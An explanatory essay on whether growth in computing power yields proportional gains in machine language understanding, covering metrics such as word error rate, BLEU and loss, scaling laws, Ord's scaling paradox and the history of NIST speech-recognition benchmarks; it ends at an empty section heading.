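# Does More Computing Power Bring Proportional Gains in Machine Understanding?

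## What is being scaled, what is measured, and what "understanding" might mean

Machine understanding of language is a computer's ability to respond appropriately to speech or text, such as by transcribing it, translating it, or answering a question about it. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and computing power has grown exponentially over the same period. This led to the expectation that understanding would improve as computing power grew, and that the growth rate of computing power could be used to forecast the improvement.

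Whether more computing power brings proportional gains in machine understanding breaks down into three questions. How does performance on language tasks change as computing grows? How much of that change did the computing cause, given that methods and data improved over the same years? Does good performance amount to understanding? A chart of error rates falling year by year shows that performance improved, but not why it improved or whether it amounts to understanding.

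### Where the expectation comes from

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it to understand and speak English. Robert Fortner recounts this in *Rest in Peas* (2010), an essay that pronounced speech recognition dead. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec held that AI machines improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers, and he estimated how much hardware would match a human mind. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the work of a retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so 100 million MIPS should match it. Computer performance was doubling roughly every year, so he expected affordable machines of that power in the 2020s.

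Moravec's evidence was a series of tasks. A program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, a patch of grey in a moving image at 10 MIPS, and a road at 100 MIPS. His speech example was Sphinx II, a 1992 program that handled a vocabulary of several thousand words from any English speaker, on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuitry. These tasks share no scale. Following a road is harder than following a line, but nobody can say whether it is twice or ten times as hard, so only the hardware side of "the same pace" can be given a number.

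Methods also changed, as Moravec pointed out. Programs that read printed text on 10-MIPS machines used hand-built detectors for the parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned typefaces from examples. Faster hardware made this learning practical, but the learning was also a new idea, and we can't tell from the series of tasks how much each contributed.

Recent versions of the claim describe a slower rate of improvement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. Under a logarithmic relationship, gains are far from proportional because each tenfold increase in resources adds only the same fixed amount of intelligence.

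### What grows

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to build or run a system. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. Because compute is a count rather than a speed, a slow machine that runs for a year can use as much of it as a fast machine that runs for a day.

Developers use training compute once, when they build a model. Training a 2010 language model from Johns Hopkins University took about 5×10¹⁶ FLOP. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5×10²⁶, ten billion times as much. Growth has been fastest in recent years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a nonprofit research institute, puts it at fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all.

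Better chips account for only a small part of this growth. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, far less than fivefold. The rest comes from using more chips and running them for longer, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending. Moravec extrapolated how much computing power $1,000 would buy, whereas the recent growth depends more on how much companies will spend on a single model.

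Compute goes into model size and training data. Model size is the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Training data is the amount of text the model learns from, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) covers 23 models, including a family that ranges from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens.

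A standard rule of thumb ties the three together. Producing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula gives about 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP for a model with 32 billion parameters trained on one pass through 18 trillion tokens. It also shows why "more compute" is an ambiguous cause. A developer who multiplies compute by ten has made the model larger, trained it on more text, or both, and the effects may differ. Some experiments hold one factor fixed. The models in the Pythia suite, for instance, vary in size but were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order.

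Inference compute is what a finished model uses each time it answers. Inference takes only the two operations per parameter for each token, so the same 32-billion-parameter model needs about 6×10¹³ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. Training it took as much compute as about 50 billion such answers. Moravec had already noticed this split in the speech software of the 1990s, which took months or years to train and then reached each customer "fully educated". For a long time inference took comparatively little compute, and nobody scaled it on purpose. Developers now scale it by letting a model write a long chain of reasoning before it replies or, in the simplest method that *Scaling Laws* describes, by having it produce several independent answers instead of one. Ten answers of equal length take ten times the compute of one, with the model itself unchanged.

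### What gets measured

For speech recognition the usual measure is word error rate, or WER. An evaluator lines up the machine's transcript with what the person said, using the alignment that needs the fewest corrections, and counts three kinds of error: substitutions (S), deletions (D), where the machine left a word out, and insertions (I), where it added one. With N as the number of words spoken:

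WER = (S + D + I) / N

*Rest in Peas* gives the example of a machine transcribing "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach". The machine substitutes "wreck" for "recognize" and "beach" for "speech", and it inserts "a" and "nice". Four errors over two spoken words give a WER of 200%. The rate can exceed 100% because a machine can insert any number of words that nobody said. Older reports often give "accuracy" instead, which usually means 100% minus the WER and would be minus 100% for this transcript.

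WER counts all word errors equally. If a speaker says "serve as the inspiration", the transcripts "serve as the installation" and "serve as an inspiration" each contain one error in four words, a WER of 25%, but only the first loses the sense of the phrase. A system can therefore halve its error rate by fixing small words with little benefit to the people who read its transcripts, while a small drop in error rate can help them a lot if it fixes the words that carry the meaning.

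Translation has no single right answer to count against. BLEU, which researchers at IBM introduced in 2002, scores a translation by the short word sequences it shares with a human one. Take this reference: "the minister resigned on Monday evening after the vote". A system produces "the minister quit on Monday evening after the vote". Of its nine single words, eight appear in the reference. So do six of its eight two-word sequences, four of its seven three-word sequences and three of its six four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.66, or 66 on the usual scale of 100. (A further penalty applies to translations shorter than the reference, since a system could otherwise score well by writing only the words it was sure of.)

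The translation is correct but scores only 66 out of 100. "The minister *returned* on Monday evening after the vote" is wrong and gets exactly the same score. Such mismatches between score and quality partly average out over thousands of sentences, so evaluators normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, but it still measures overlap with one person's wording.

Language models have a more general measure, loss, which needs no human judge. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model gives every possible next word a probability; note the figure for "chocolate". Do the same for the other words, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

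loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(word | the words before it)

Say the model gave "really" a probability of 0.05, "like" 0.2 and "chocolate" 0.02. The negative logarithms are 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91, and their average, the loss, is 2.84. A model that gave each word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. No model can reach that on ordinary text, because the earlier words don't determine whether the sentence ends in "chocolate" or "jazz". Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 17, which means the average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 17 equally likely words. "Cross-entropy" and "log-perplexity" are other names for the loss.

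Loss also measures compression. Under an ideal code, a word with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to store, so the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits the text takes to store. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, builds on this equivalence. He describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or predictor, on a very large body of data, and proposes that developers use perplexity as a common measure. The post gives the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the test text was a fixed, held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Holding text out matters because a model that had memorised the sample would score well without being any better at prediction.

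Even so, loss is easy to misread because it depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises this as one objection to comparing different companies' figures. If "chocolate" is one token with probability 0.02, its loss is 3.91. If it is split into "choc" with probability 0.025 and "olate" with probability 0.8, the average loss per token drops to 1.96, even though the probability of the whole word is still 0.02 and the prediction is no better.

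Loss also leaves out part of what makes a model useful. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Kaplan stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Raschka warns that loss measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks, but finds it striking how well loss tracks the performance people perceive.

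The curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 have dates on the horizontal axis. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training FLOP. Judging whether returns are proportional requires that plot, because a company may have changed its compute, data and methods all at once between one date and the next.

### Three senses of "understanding"

People who disagree about whether machines understand language often mean different things by "understand". It can mean reliable performance on a task, including on cases that are new to the system. It can mean an internal structure with states that mirror what the text is about. Or it can mean that the words are about the world for the system itself, and not only for the people who read its output.

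A small example shows how these senses of "understanding" differ. Suppose a machine reads, "Anna walks two blocks north, one block east and two blocks south. Where is she now?" and correctly answers that she is one block east of where she started. If it also answers correctly for every other route of up to ten blocks, it understands in the performance sense on those routes.

There are at least two ways to build such a machine. One is a table that stores the answer to each possible route, which is feasible because there are only about a million routes of exactly ten blocks. The other is a program that keeps two numbers, blocks north and blocks east, and updates them as it reads. Both give identical answers for routes of up to ten blocks, so their scores are the same, but a researcher can tell them apart by examining how they work inside. The program's two numbers represent Anna's position,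 and changing them halfway through the story shifts the final answer by the corresponding distance. The table lacks this internal structure.

The same program could also track money, with "north" meaning a dollar paid into an account, "south" a dollar taken out, and "east" and "west" the same for euros. Every answer it gives would still be correct as bookkeeping. The people using the program decide whether its numbers are about streets or money; nothing inside it settles that. Someone who thinks understanding requires meaning in the fuller sense will say that the program lacks it. John Searle, and later Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, built their arguments on this gap between correct answers and meaning. A possible reply is that the swap works only because the example is so small, and that no such swap would fit a whole language.

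Good structure doesn't guarantee good performance either. In the early 1990s Microsoft Research built MindNet, a program that linked each word in a dictionary to every definition that mentioned it. For "The driver struck the ball", MindNet followed the links from "driver" through "golf" to "ball" and concluded that the driver was a golf club. That is a sensible reading, but the sentence could also mean that a motorist ran into a party. Although MindNet held an explicit web of relations between words, it had not met its goal of resolving ambiguous text when Microsoft shelved it in 2005, as *Rest in Peas* reports. Fortner's essay also argues that linking words to other words does not capture all of what a word means, an objection that concerns the fuller sense of meaning.

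WER, BLEU and loss all score a system's output, so plotting them against time or compute directly measures understanding only in the performance sense. To learn about internal structure, researchers have to examine and alter the model's internal states, and a falling loss is at best indirect evidence of what they will find. Meaning in the fuller sense has no agreed scale, so it is hard to say what a proportional gain in it would be.

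## What "proportional" can mean: linear, logarithmic, power-law and S-shaped returns

Strictly speaking, returns are proportional when ten times the compute gives ten times the result. Altman's claim that intelligence goes as the logarithm of resources describes something much weaker, and research on scaling turns up two further curves. With C for compute and P for performance, the four relations are:

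- linear: P = k × C
- logarithmic: P = a + b × log₁₀ C
- power law: P = k × C^γ
- S-shaped: P = 1 / (1 + (C₀ / C)^s)

The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. In the power law, γ is the exponent. In the S-shaped curve, C₀ is the compute at which the system gets half the answers right. Suppose a system scores 10 today. More compute then gives these scores, depending on the curve:

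| Returns | Today | 10× compute | 100× | 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Logarithmic, 10 points per tenfold | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Power law, exponent 0.3 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 79 |
| S-shaped, % correct | 10 | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| Power law for an error, exponent −0.05 | 10 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 7.1 |

With logarithmic returns, each equal gain in score takes more compute than the last. If today's compute is one unit and gives a score of 10, and each tenfold increase adds 10 points, then going from 10 to 20 takes nine more units and going from 30 to 40 takes 900 more. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the score by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. An exponent of 0.3 roughly doubles the score each time, and an exponent of 1 makes the relation linear.

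The S-shaped curve is the easiest to misread. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine, but someone who saw only the rise from 10% to 50% would report a breakthrough, and someone who saw only the rise from 90% to 99% would report that progress had nearly stopped.

Researchers usually tell the curves apart by plotting them. Logarithmic returns form a straight line when the compute axis is logarithmic, and a power law forms one when both axes are logarithmic. This test is weak when the exponent is small. The error in the last row falls by 1.1, then 1.0, then 0.9, so with a little noise a logarithmic curve would fit almost as well.

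### The scaling laws for language models

That last row uses the exponent from the best-known measurement of returns to compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Loss followed a power law in each input, as long as the other inputs weren't holding the model back:

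- loss ∝ parameters^−0.076
- loss ∝ tokens^−0.095
- loss ∝ compute^−0.050

The compute exponent of 0.05 applies when the developer divides the budget between model size and training text in the best way. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Halving the loss requires 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much, because compute^0.05 has to double.

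The exponent was small, but the compute law held over eight orders of magnitude. Varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. A laboratory could therefore train small models and forecast how a much larger one would perform.

One thing about the formula can't be right for ever. It lets loss fall towards zero, and no model can predict ordinary text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve would have to flatten, though they saw no sign of it in their range. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the limit into the formula. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this, with N for parameters and D for training tokens:

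loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor of this text would have. The other two terms are penalties that shrink with scale, the middle one for a limited number of parameters and the last for limited training.

The two groups also disagreed about how to spend a bigger budget. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's group recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's group found that both should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the model and normally shrinks as a run nears its end. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for every run and measured the loss before the learning rate had come down, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

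Hoffmann's group tested their recipe by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher. None of that gain came from extra compute, so a curve through each year's best models mixes the effect of more compute with the effect of using it better.

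The constants didn't survive unchanged. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts, and fitted the formula again:

loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding had also made the published exponents less accurate. The error margins were far too narrow, since margins that tight would have needed about 600,000 training runs. The old constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, which was odd given that Chinchilla itself used 20. The new constants imply a ratio of about 20.

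The refit also raises the estimated returns to compute. When a developer splits compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the avoidable loss (the part above the floor) falls as a power law with exponent αβ / (α + β), where α and β are the exponents for parameters and tokens. This exponent is about 0.155 with the original constants and 0.178 with the new ones. Halving the avoidable loss therefore takes about 50 times as much compute, down from about 90 times under the original fit.

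For Chinchilla, the new formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which 0.16 is avoidable. Ten times the compute would bring the total to about 1.92. The same improvement would be a cut of under 3% in the total loss and a third in the avoidable loss.

The floor and the exponents can differ from one fit to another. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and got a floor of about 1.87 and a value of 0.353 for both exponents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that exponents this close together keep the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant as budgets grow.

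*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula describes DeepMind's runs well when fitted to all of them. When it is fitted only to smaller runs, its predictions for larger ones get worse as the gap in compute widens. Hoffmann's group had already seen a slight bend in their data.

Developers also have good reason to depart from the optimal curve, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less computing power to run. A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, more than 500 per parameter.

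### Ord's scaling paradox

People at AI companies have cited these laws as the reason to build ever larger models. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the same laws show how badly the method scales.

Ord starts with a chart that OpenAI published for o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering. The share of competition maths problems it solved rises in a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so equal steps in accuracy need exponentially more compute. Computer scientists usually take exponential growth in compute as a sign that a method can't handle the problem, since brute-force search also grows this way. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each visibly improved on the model before, using about 70 times as much compute. Ord remarks that in most other activities, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

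Next he takes the 2020 power law and defines accuracy as 1 / loss. If loss goes as compute^−0.05, accuracy goes as compute^(1/20), and therefore:

compute = k × accuracy²⁰

Doubling accuracy requires doubling compute 20 times, so the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. The data needed grows as the 11th power and the number of parameters as the 13th. Power-law growth is slower than exponential growth, and computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow as a fixed power of the desired result, but the powers they meet in practice are rarely above three.

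Better algorithms don't change Ord's argument. He uses Epoch AI's estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, which lowers k but leaves the exponent of 20 unchanged. The Chinchilla results are slightly worse, because the curve of loss against compute bends away from a power law, so that reducing loss takes even more compute. He concludes that the laws show predictable but poor scaling.

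The arithmetic is right, but the exponent of 20 depends heavily on defining accuracy as 1 / loss. If accuracy is instead 1 / (loss − 1.82), where 1.82 is the floor in the refitted formula, compute grows as about the 5.6th power of accuracy. Accuracy could also reasonably be defined as e^−loss, the typical probability that a model gives to the word that actually comes next. At a loss of 3, that probability is 5%. Doubling it to 10% takes about 190 times the compute on the 2020 curve, compared with a million times for halving the loss.

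These alternatives reduce the paradox but don't remove it, since a factor of 50 or 190 for a single doubling is still far from proportional. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) likewise concludes that scaling takes an unsustainable amount of energy even after allowing for a floor.

### Why poor returns can still give steady progress

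Ord gives two replies to his own argument. One is that compute doesn't stand still. If performance is a + b × log₁₀ C, and compute multiplies by g every year, then after t years:

P = starting level + (b × log₁₀ g) × t

If compute grows exponentially, logarithmic returns form a straight line when plotted against time. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 17 months, and even the millionfold increase that halves the loss on Kaplan's curve takes less than nine years.

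Progress over time has looked steady on some measures. Epoch AI combines many tests into a capabilities index, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, GPT-5 scored 150.0 that August, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. Scores rose by about one and a quarter points a month in both periods, though not all of the gain came from compute.

This reply does not change how much compute each gain in performance requires. It holds as long as someone keeps paying for more compute, and most of the recent growth in compute has come from higher spending. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) adds that the laws count abstract operations and leave out the resources needed to carry them out. Engineers can therefore lower the cost of each gain by making operations cheaper, without changing the exponent.

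The other reply is that the value of a gain may rise faster than the score. Say each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points, and each ten points multiplies what customers will pay by some factor R. If R is 3, revenue grows much more slowly than compute, but if R is 12, it grows faster, even though the score shows strongly diminishing returns. Ord thinks returns of this kind would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

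Long tasks show how R could be large. If any error ruins the task and errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step makes an unreliable system fairly dependable. The scaling laws can't predict whether customers will pay accordingly, because that depends on the product.

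### Five fields where people kept buying more compute

Diminishing returns to compute are much older than language models. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected decades of records from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Thompson and other co-authors had found a similar dependence in machine learning, translation included, two years earlier. In all five fields, performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of computing power:

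| Field | Gain from 10× the computing power | Variation explained by computing | Growth in computing per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% |
| Weather | 0.33 °F less error, three days ahead | 73–94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 70% |

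Elo is a rating system in which a given gap in points always means the same odds of winning. The range for weather covers forecasts from three to seven days ahead. The figures for proteins and oil are the least reliable. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding had usable data on computing. The oil figure covers one company, and Thompson and colleagues removed a time trend from it because drilling gets harder as the easy sites run out.

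In chess, growth in computing power has made up for diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase adds 242 Elo points and, at 38% growth a year, takes about seven years, which works out to 34 points a year. Chess programs actually gained 37.6 points a year. In weather forecasting, the average error three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while the US weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

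The "variation explained" column measures how closely the results follow a line drawn against computing power. It can overstate the effect of computing power, because programs also improved over the same years. In chess, according to research that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to reach that level a few years later. So the 12% of variation that the chess figures leave for everything except computing looks far too small.

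Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on experiments within each field. Forecasters, for example, run a calculation for two hours instead of one and check whether the forecast improves. When planning its hardware, the Deep Blue team expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, a little below the 242 in the historical data. So the gain per tenfold increase looks roughly right for chess, but "88% of the variation" doesn't mean that computing caused 88% of the progress.

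The owners spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines although each extra unit of computing did less than the last, which suggests that they valued the small gains. Even a third of a degree can matter when US weather forecasts are worth, by one estimate, $31.5 billion a year and an offshore oil well costs about $650 million.

### The same results in different units

Thompson and colleagues call the returns in chess logarithmic, and in Elo points they are. But Elo is itself a logarithm of the odds of winning. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out the formula, in which a player with a lead of d points wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 242 points therefore means odds of about four to one. Take two equally good chess programs, give one of them more compute, apply the historical average, and leave draws aside:

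| Compute advantage | None | 10× | 100× | 1,000× | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo lead | 0 | 242 | 484 | 726 | logarithmic |
| Odds of winning | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 65 to 1 | power law, exponent 0.6 |
| Games won | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% | upper half of an S |

All three rows describe the same games, so the shape of the returns to compute depends on the units used to measure them.

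Speech recognition raises the same problem in a simpler form. A hypothetical system's accuracy might rise from 80% to 90% and then to 95%, with each step requiring ten times the compute. The gain in accuracy falls from 10 points to 5, so returns seem to be shrinking even on a logarithmic axis. But the error rate halves each time, from 20% to 10% to 5%, which is a power law. The average distance between errors grows from 5 words to 10 to 20, so the second step adds twice as much as the first.

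The unit that matters depends on the use. Someone who corrects transcripts by hand has 10 fewer words per hundred to fix after the first step and another 5 fewer after the second, so their gains shrink. Someone who dictates short commands and must start again after every mistake cares more about the distance between errors. The returns aren't proportional in any of these units, since a hundred times the compute gives at most four times the result.

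Researchers can make returns proportional, but only by choosing a unit that guarantees that result. They sometimes measure progress in effective compute, the amount of compute an older method would need to match a new model. If the method stays the same, ten times the compute is ten times the effective compute by definition. The unit is useful for comparing the efficiency of algorithms, but as Lewis points out, ten times the effective compute doesn't make a model ten times as capable.

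### Whether general capability has a scale at all

Words and chess games can be counted, but claims about returns to compute often concern something broader, such as intelligence or understanding in general. Lewis argues that no existing measure can support these broader claims.

His argument starts from the difference between ranking things and measuring them. Temperature in degrees Celsius has equal steps, so a rise from 10 to 20 is as large as one from 20 to 30. Exam marks normally just rank people. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would say 50% better. A researcher can talk about the rate of progress or the returns to scale only if equal steps in the test score match equal steps in the skill tested, and equal steps in that skill match equal steps in general capability.

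Loss has exact units, but halving it doesn't mean a model understands twice as much, just as halving someone's reaction time doesn't make them twice as clever. The equal steps in Epoch AI's index come from an assumption about the curve that links capability to test scores. Under that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a typical test is one unit, and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. Other curves fit the scores about as well and would space the models somewhat differently.

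Lewis thinks time horizons give absurd results as a measure of capability, even though they have a natural unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's chance of completing it drops to 50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 reached 719. If capability is proportional to the time horizon, that one update was a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. Lewis also shows that a model's horizon doubles with each gain of about 6 percentage points in the share of METR's tasks it completes. Steady gains in score therefore appear as exponential growth when the same results are plotted in minutes.

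This affects current disputes over whether AI progress is accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. Lewis suggests that part of the speed-up may come from the tests. Around 2024, test designers released many new reasoning benchmarks that separate similar models more sharply, which would stretch that part of the scale. He calls his evidence "far from conclusive". Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares Epoch's index with one from Anthropic that gives a different picture. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks.

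*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes the point with FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard maths problems. A jump of 20 percentage points might mean that a model has become much better at mathematics, or that it has picked up one skill that unlocks 60 similar problems. The post is less critical of measures whose units mean something outside the test, including METR's time horizons, which Lewis judges more harshly. A reader commenting on the post defends ordinary test scores on the grounds that people use them to judge each other's skills and that they sort people into jobs tolerably well. That is a fair defence of using tests to rank models, but it doesn't show that each point represents the same gain in ability, as a claim about proportional returns would require.

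Lewis thinks some comparisons of size are possible. People can often tell that one gap is much larger than another without a unit for either, as when they compare how democratic three countries are. He also leaves open the possibility of a proper scale for intelligence. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm. Physicists settled what counted as an equal step in temperature by improving their instruments and their theory of heat together over a long time. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence yet.

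## Speech recognition: what error rates did as computing grew

Speech recognition has an unusually long record of published scores because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept them. From 1987 NIST gave the same test recordings to competing research groups, many of them working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and published their word error rates. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments* recounts that the programme's managers set a harder task whenever one became easy. The record therefore has a separate curve for each kind of speech.

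### The curves up to 2001

The early tests used read speech. In the Resource Management test, volunteers read aloud queries to a naval database, such as "Are there fourteen ships at sea", from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reports that the best error rate fell from about 20% to 3.6% over roughly four years. NIST moved on to sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and then to radio and television news. In a 1995 pilot test with broadcasts, the best system got 27% of the words wrong. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that this figure fell to 16.2% in 1997 and 13.5% in 1998.

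Telephone conversation was much harder. In the Switchboard recordings, people chat by phone about a set topic such as credit cards, with false starts, "uh"s and unfinished sentences. A recogniser that was among the best on newspaper text got about 67% of the words wrong when researchers first tried it on these calls. By 1996 the error rate was about 40%. ISIP, a speech research institute at Mississippi State University, lists the results from autumn 1997, when the best systems had error rates of 35.1% on a second batch of Switchboard calls and 53.7% on CallHome, a collection of calls between relatives and friends. The Switchboard error rate fell to about 20% by 2001, then levelled off.

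The 1998 broadcast test also allows a rare direct comparison of error rates at different amounts of computing. Groups could enter a system with no limit on running time, or one that finished within ten times the length of the recording. The best unlimited system took about 2,000 times the length of the recording and had an error rate of 13.5%. The best fast system had an error rate of 16.1%. So 200 times the computing came with 16% fewer errors, or about 7% fewer for each tenfold increase. Different teams built the two systems, so this is only a rough estimate. For comparison, the best error rate had fallen by 17% over the previous year, though on a new set of recordings.

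### Machines against listeners

Lippmann collected every experiment he could find in which people and machines had transcribed the same or similar speech:

| Test | Best machine | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (strings with any error) | 0.72% | 0.009% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 5% | 1.6% |
| Naval queries | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Words with no helpful context | 17% | 2% |
| Newspaper sentences in car noise | 12.8% | 1% |
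| Business news, cheap microphone | 24% | 0.8% |
| Telephone conversation | 43% | 4% |

Machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people. The fourth row explains part of the gap. Recognisers of the time relied heavily on information about which words tend to follow which, and without it the naval-query system's error rate rose from 3.6% to 17%. Listeners in a comparable experiment got 98% of the words right even in nonsense sentences, so they were better at hearing the sounds. In another experiment, people held a telephone conversation and later read a transcript of it aloud. The machine's error rate was 52.6% on the conversation and 28.8% on the reading. The words were the same, so the difference came from how people talk in conversation.

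Both columns slightly understate the error rates. Lippmann took the best machine for each test, although no single machine did well on all of them. The experimenters let listeners replay the recordings and corrected their spelling, and some used the majority vote of three listeners, which could halve the errors. The 4% for telephone conversation is an estimate of how many mistakes court reporters and temporary staff had made in typing up the calls, not the result of a listening experiment. Twenty years later, the claims that machines had caught up with people depended on this number.

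Opinion in the field was already split over whether the gap between machines and people would close by itself. At a National Academy of Sciences colloquium in 1993, John Makhoul and Richard Schwartz presented *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* (1994), which described a "qualitative change" that would put recognition within reach of anyone with a workstation. The underlying technology was the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states, each producing a short slice of sound, and searches for the words most likely to have produced the recording. Many participants held that machines made only about ten times as many errors as people, and that a recogniser as good as a person would look much like existing ones.

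Stephen Levinson disagreed, and explained why in *Speech Recognition Technology* (1995). He compared the field to astronomy before Newton. By adding more and more epicycles, astronomers could predict the positions of planets very well, even better than the first sun-centred models did, but they could not explain the forces that moved them. Similarly, speech researchers were improving transcription while ignoring meaning, which is what speech is for. He thought that a machine able to extract the meaning would produce the transcript with no extra work. He also borrowed the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's warning that someone climbing a tree to reach the moon starts in the right direction but runs out of tree. Levinson said that advances in microelectronics, which had little to do with speech research, had made it possible to run recognisers on cheap machines. He expected improvement to be painfully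 slow at first, and human-level recognition to be everywhere in 40 to 50 years, after a scientific revolution.

If each tenfold increase in computing removes 7% of the errors, removing 90% of them, which would close a gap of "only an order of magnitude", takes about 10³⁰ times the computing. The 7% is too rough for that figure to be a forecast, but it shows that faster machines running the same kind of system were not going to close the gap.

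### How many hours of speech would be enough?

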